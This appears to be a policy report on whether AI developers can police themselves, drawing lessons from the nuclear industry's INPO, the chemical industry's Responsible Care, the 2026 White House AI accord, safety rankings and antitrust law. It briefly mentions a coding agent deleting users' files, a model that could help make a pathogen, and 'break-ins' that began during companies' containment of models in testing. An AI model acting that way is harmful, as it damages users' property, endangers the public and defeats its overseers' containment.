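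A pool would also do more about accidents than about misuse, because a foreign developer of an open-weight model might never join, a gap that national laws share. Even a developer that did join would be hard to insure. An insurer worried about a factory can demand repairs or end the policy the next year, but neither step affects copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The insurer would have to charge at release for everything anyone might ever do with the model.

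## Raising the floor through industry norms and peer pressure

The owners of American nuclear plants share the cost of a large accident, and they inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. INPO is probably the best-known success of an industry policing itself. American chemical companies tried something similar in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Their programme, Responsible Care, attracted many of the more polluting companies but, at least in its early years, did not make them clean up any faster.

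### How INPO inspects and grades plants

Before Three Mile Island, each company largely ran its plants alone. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on INPO and the industry's transformation, Joseph Rees reports that officials remembered every utility as an "island unto itself". After the accident, the owners realised that a disaster at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

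In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO, and described how INPO's inspections worked by then. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks on site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and checked whether the plant found and fixed its own faults. INPO inspected each site every two years. In 2010 it covered 104 reactors on 66 sites with about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 per reactor. It paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

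INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grades from the public. Once a year, its president tells the chief executives of all 26 companies every site's grade in a private meeting. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting, and they may offer to lend staff. A grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO hasn't given a 5 since the late 1980s.

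INPO now also monitors plants between inspections. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), a company can use data from its reactors to compare them with one another and with the whole industry.

Plants face financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looks at the grades at least once a year and charges better plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and might still lose its cover. No company had left by 2011. INPO also meets the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and tells it about plants with serious problems.

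INPO needed the NRC in its most famous case. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems throughout Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some workers were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and more letters, but the company did too little, and in March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan. Several top executives lost their jobs, and the rest of the industry took INPO seriously after that.

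### How much of the improvement had other causes

American nuclear plants produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the National Commission reported a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every utility with a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, so researchers have no non-members to compare with. The NRC became stricter at the same time. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell describe how it inspected plants more often, demanded more detailed reports of abnormal events and, in the late 1980s, kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe.

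Ownership also mattered. From the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to compete in electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the two groups before and after the sales and found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections can't easily explain the difference. Hausman suggests that the new owners managed and maintained their plants better because unplanned shutdowns cost them profits, but warns that this depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. The sales, half of which happened in 2001 or later, came too late to explain the improvements of the 1980s.

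INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. INPO had been inspecting the plant for about two decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of being too gentle with some plants and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. INPO probably deserves some credit for safer plants, but what happened at Peach Bottom is better evidence of this than the national statistics, which can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

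### Responsible Care

Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to keep reducing its waste but let it decide how much and how, so it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for falling short of the codes.

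*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked. It used the reports American plants must file on their toxic chemical releases, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Some toxic chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox divided each release by the amount that would require emergency action if a plant spilled it. For arsenic that amount is one pound, and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000 pounds. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. They then compared each plant's score with the score they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry, so that size alone didn't make a plant look bad.

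Companies were more likely to join if they were large, well known, or polluted more than expected. The whole industry's emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler analyses they improved more slowly. That difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm or plant with itself over time, though this method could detect an effect only at those that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

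An industry association that doesn't check its members is most attractive to companies with poor records. Suppose membership costs $1 million a year, and following the association's code would cost a polluting company another $5 million. The reputation gained from membership is worth $4 million to the polluter and $2 million to a clean company. Without checks, the polluter joins, ignores the code and gains $3 million. If the association checks its members and expels those that break the code, the polluter would have to spend $6 million for a benefit of $4 million, so it stays out. The clean company already follows the code, so it gains $1 million in both cases.

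In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes, including Responsible Care, and found this kind of adverse selection in those with no explicit penalty for ignoring the rules. Lenox draws on that comparison in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) and points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others.

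Expulsion would protect the programme's reputation, but the polluter in the example would be no cleaner outside it. To raise the industry's minimum standard, a scheme also has to make it expensive for firms to be outside. INPO does this through insurance, whereas a chemical company could leave Responsible Care and carry on much as before.

The chemical industry tightened the programme after King and Lenox's study. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. Later research on the programme's early years found mixed results. In two studies published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership increased plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by about 69%. Companies had more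 reason to prevent accidents, because an explosion is much more noticeable than routine emissions and damages the company's own plant. The National Commission also viewed the programme more favourably, citing an analysis that credited its success to executives who pressured non-compliant companies at industry meetings.

### Which AI laggards have joined anything

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Four more companies signed later. Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by late 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the deadline, so the deadline probably had some effect. The other eight, including Mistral and Z.ai, faced no penalty.

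The Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers share safety research and information about threats, is more selective. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Members have to show a commitment to safety, so the Forum probably won't attract the worst companies the way Responsible Care did, but it has little influence over companies it would not admit.

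The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the one-page text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but did not sign, the article notes. These companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

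The accord originally had no timetable, but in December the companies agreed to some dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

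The five lowest-rated developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index have taken little part in any of this:

| Developer, lowest score first | Signed in Seoul | Has published a framework | In the Frontier Model Forum by 2024 | Signed the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
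| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No |

xAI is the only one of the five based in the United States, and the only one in the accord. It will be a useful test. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and the accord requires it to have one by the end of the year.

### How AI compares with nuclear power and chemicals

A shared reputation is not enough to make self-policing work, since the nuclear and chemical industries each had one. It may only explain why industries try it. Nash found that American trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster at one could lead governments to restrict them all. But a chatbot's unhappy users can switch to a competitor, so a company can also gain from a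 competitor's accident. A nuclear utility in 1980 sold electricity in its own region at regulated prices, so it had little to gain from another utility's accident and little to lose by helping that utility. The competition that came later does not seem to have ended self-policing, as INPO still inspects the reactors that utilities sold.

The small number of companies is more encouraging. About a dozen developers are near the frontier, fewer than INPO's 26 members and far fewer than the 1,500 chemical companies, so their chief executives could all meet in one room. However, unlike a nuclear operator, which needs a government licence, a new AI developer can start up in any country without joining an industry body.

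INPO's members also know how well each plant is doing. Outsiders can measure how easily an AI model's safeguards break, but they can't see how a company contains a model during tests, which is where OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins began. None of the accord's four steps lets one company inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the signers were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. If the auditors used the same tests and somebody showed all six chief executives the results together, the arrangement would be much closer to INPO's.

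Self-regulation in AI differs most from INPO on penalties. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need punishment from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know how a company behaves. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King similarly advises in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", and that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

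Finance offers a discouraging precedent. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment banks, let the largest of them assess their own risks under a voluntary programme meant to fill a gap that Congress had left in the law. Bear Stearns and others failed to prepare for a sharp fall in house prices, and in 2008 the Commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The accord also fills a gap left by Congress, but it has external auditors, a safeguard that the banks' programme lacked.

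### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer can push others to improve by competing with them, which it calls a "race to the top". If customers prefer the safer model, or good researchers prefer the safer employer, competitors have to catch up. The early history of safety frameworks gives this some support. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Seoul commitments.

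Critics reply that the race is slow and that some companies never enter it. Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, just before the Seoul deadline. The leaders have also weakened their pledges since then, so a company catching up now has less to match.

Competition also improves only the kinds of safety that customers notice. If a coding agent deletes people's files, they complain and may leave, and the developer will hurry to fix it. A developer whose model would help somebody make a pathogen loses no customers over it and may gain a few. The race to the top can therefore improve safety at the typical firm without improving it at the laggards.

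### Whether a ranking has changed a laggard

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place in the 2026 index is weak evidence that a bad ranking prompted it to improve. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with paying people who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. But Meta's grade rose only from D to D+, and it would have come fourth without improving, because every other company that had a D in the previous edition fell. The improvements may also be due more to the approaching legal deadlines than to the index.

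xAI went the other way, from fourth place to seventh. Its earlier D, published for everyone to see, did not lead to better safety practice that the reviewers could find. They reported gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities and no procedure linking those tests to decisions about release. xAI also stopped answering the Institute's survey. A developer that dislikes its grade can simply provide less information next time, whereas a nuclear plant can't keep INPO's inspectors out without risking its insurance.

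A published minimum with a deadline has done slightly better. xAI published a draft framework for the Seoul deadline, but finished it late and released Grok 4 in the meantime without publishing the usual test results. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for safeguards is harder to satisfy on paper, but it is too new to know whether it has changed a developer's behaviour. So far, no ranking or published minimum has clearly made a low-rated developer much safer.

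### Competition law

Companies that want to discipline a laggard also have to consider competition law, which limits agreements between rivals. As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition.

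Sharing a safety test or a warning about a new jailbreak would probably be legal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. A joint pause is legally riskier. If several developers agreed to stop training whenever a model failed a safety test, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, one of the main things the Act exists to prevent. When Anthropic delayed its training run in November, it avoided this problem by acting alone.

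People harmed by an illegal agreement can claim three times their losses, so if a pause cost customers $100 million, the companies could owe $300 million. A law on joint research limits claims to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

Penalizing laggards raises a similar difficulty. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits how far firms in an industry can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. If six of the largest AI companies jointly refused to deal with a smaller competitor, it could accuse them of an illegal boycott, and they would have to persuade a court that safety was their real reason. A regulator can impose the penalties instead. At Peach Bottom, the industry's inspectors reported the problems and the NRC ordered the shutdown, so the other utilities never had to agree on a punishment.

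Legal uncertainty may deter companies even from agreements that a court would allow. In December 2024 the two American competition authorities, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead proposes new guidelines that protect safety research, and a change in the law to allow short pauses in response to specific dangers. Developers can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out. Andrew Ferguson voted against withdrawing the guidelines and was chairing the FTC by March 2026. He is now also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the December deadlines with the six companies.
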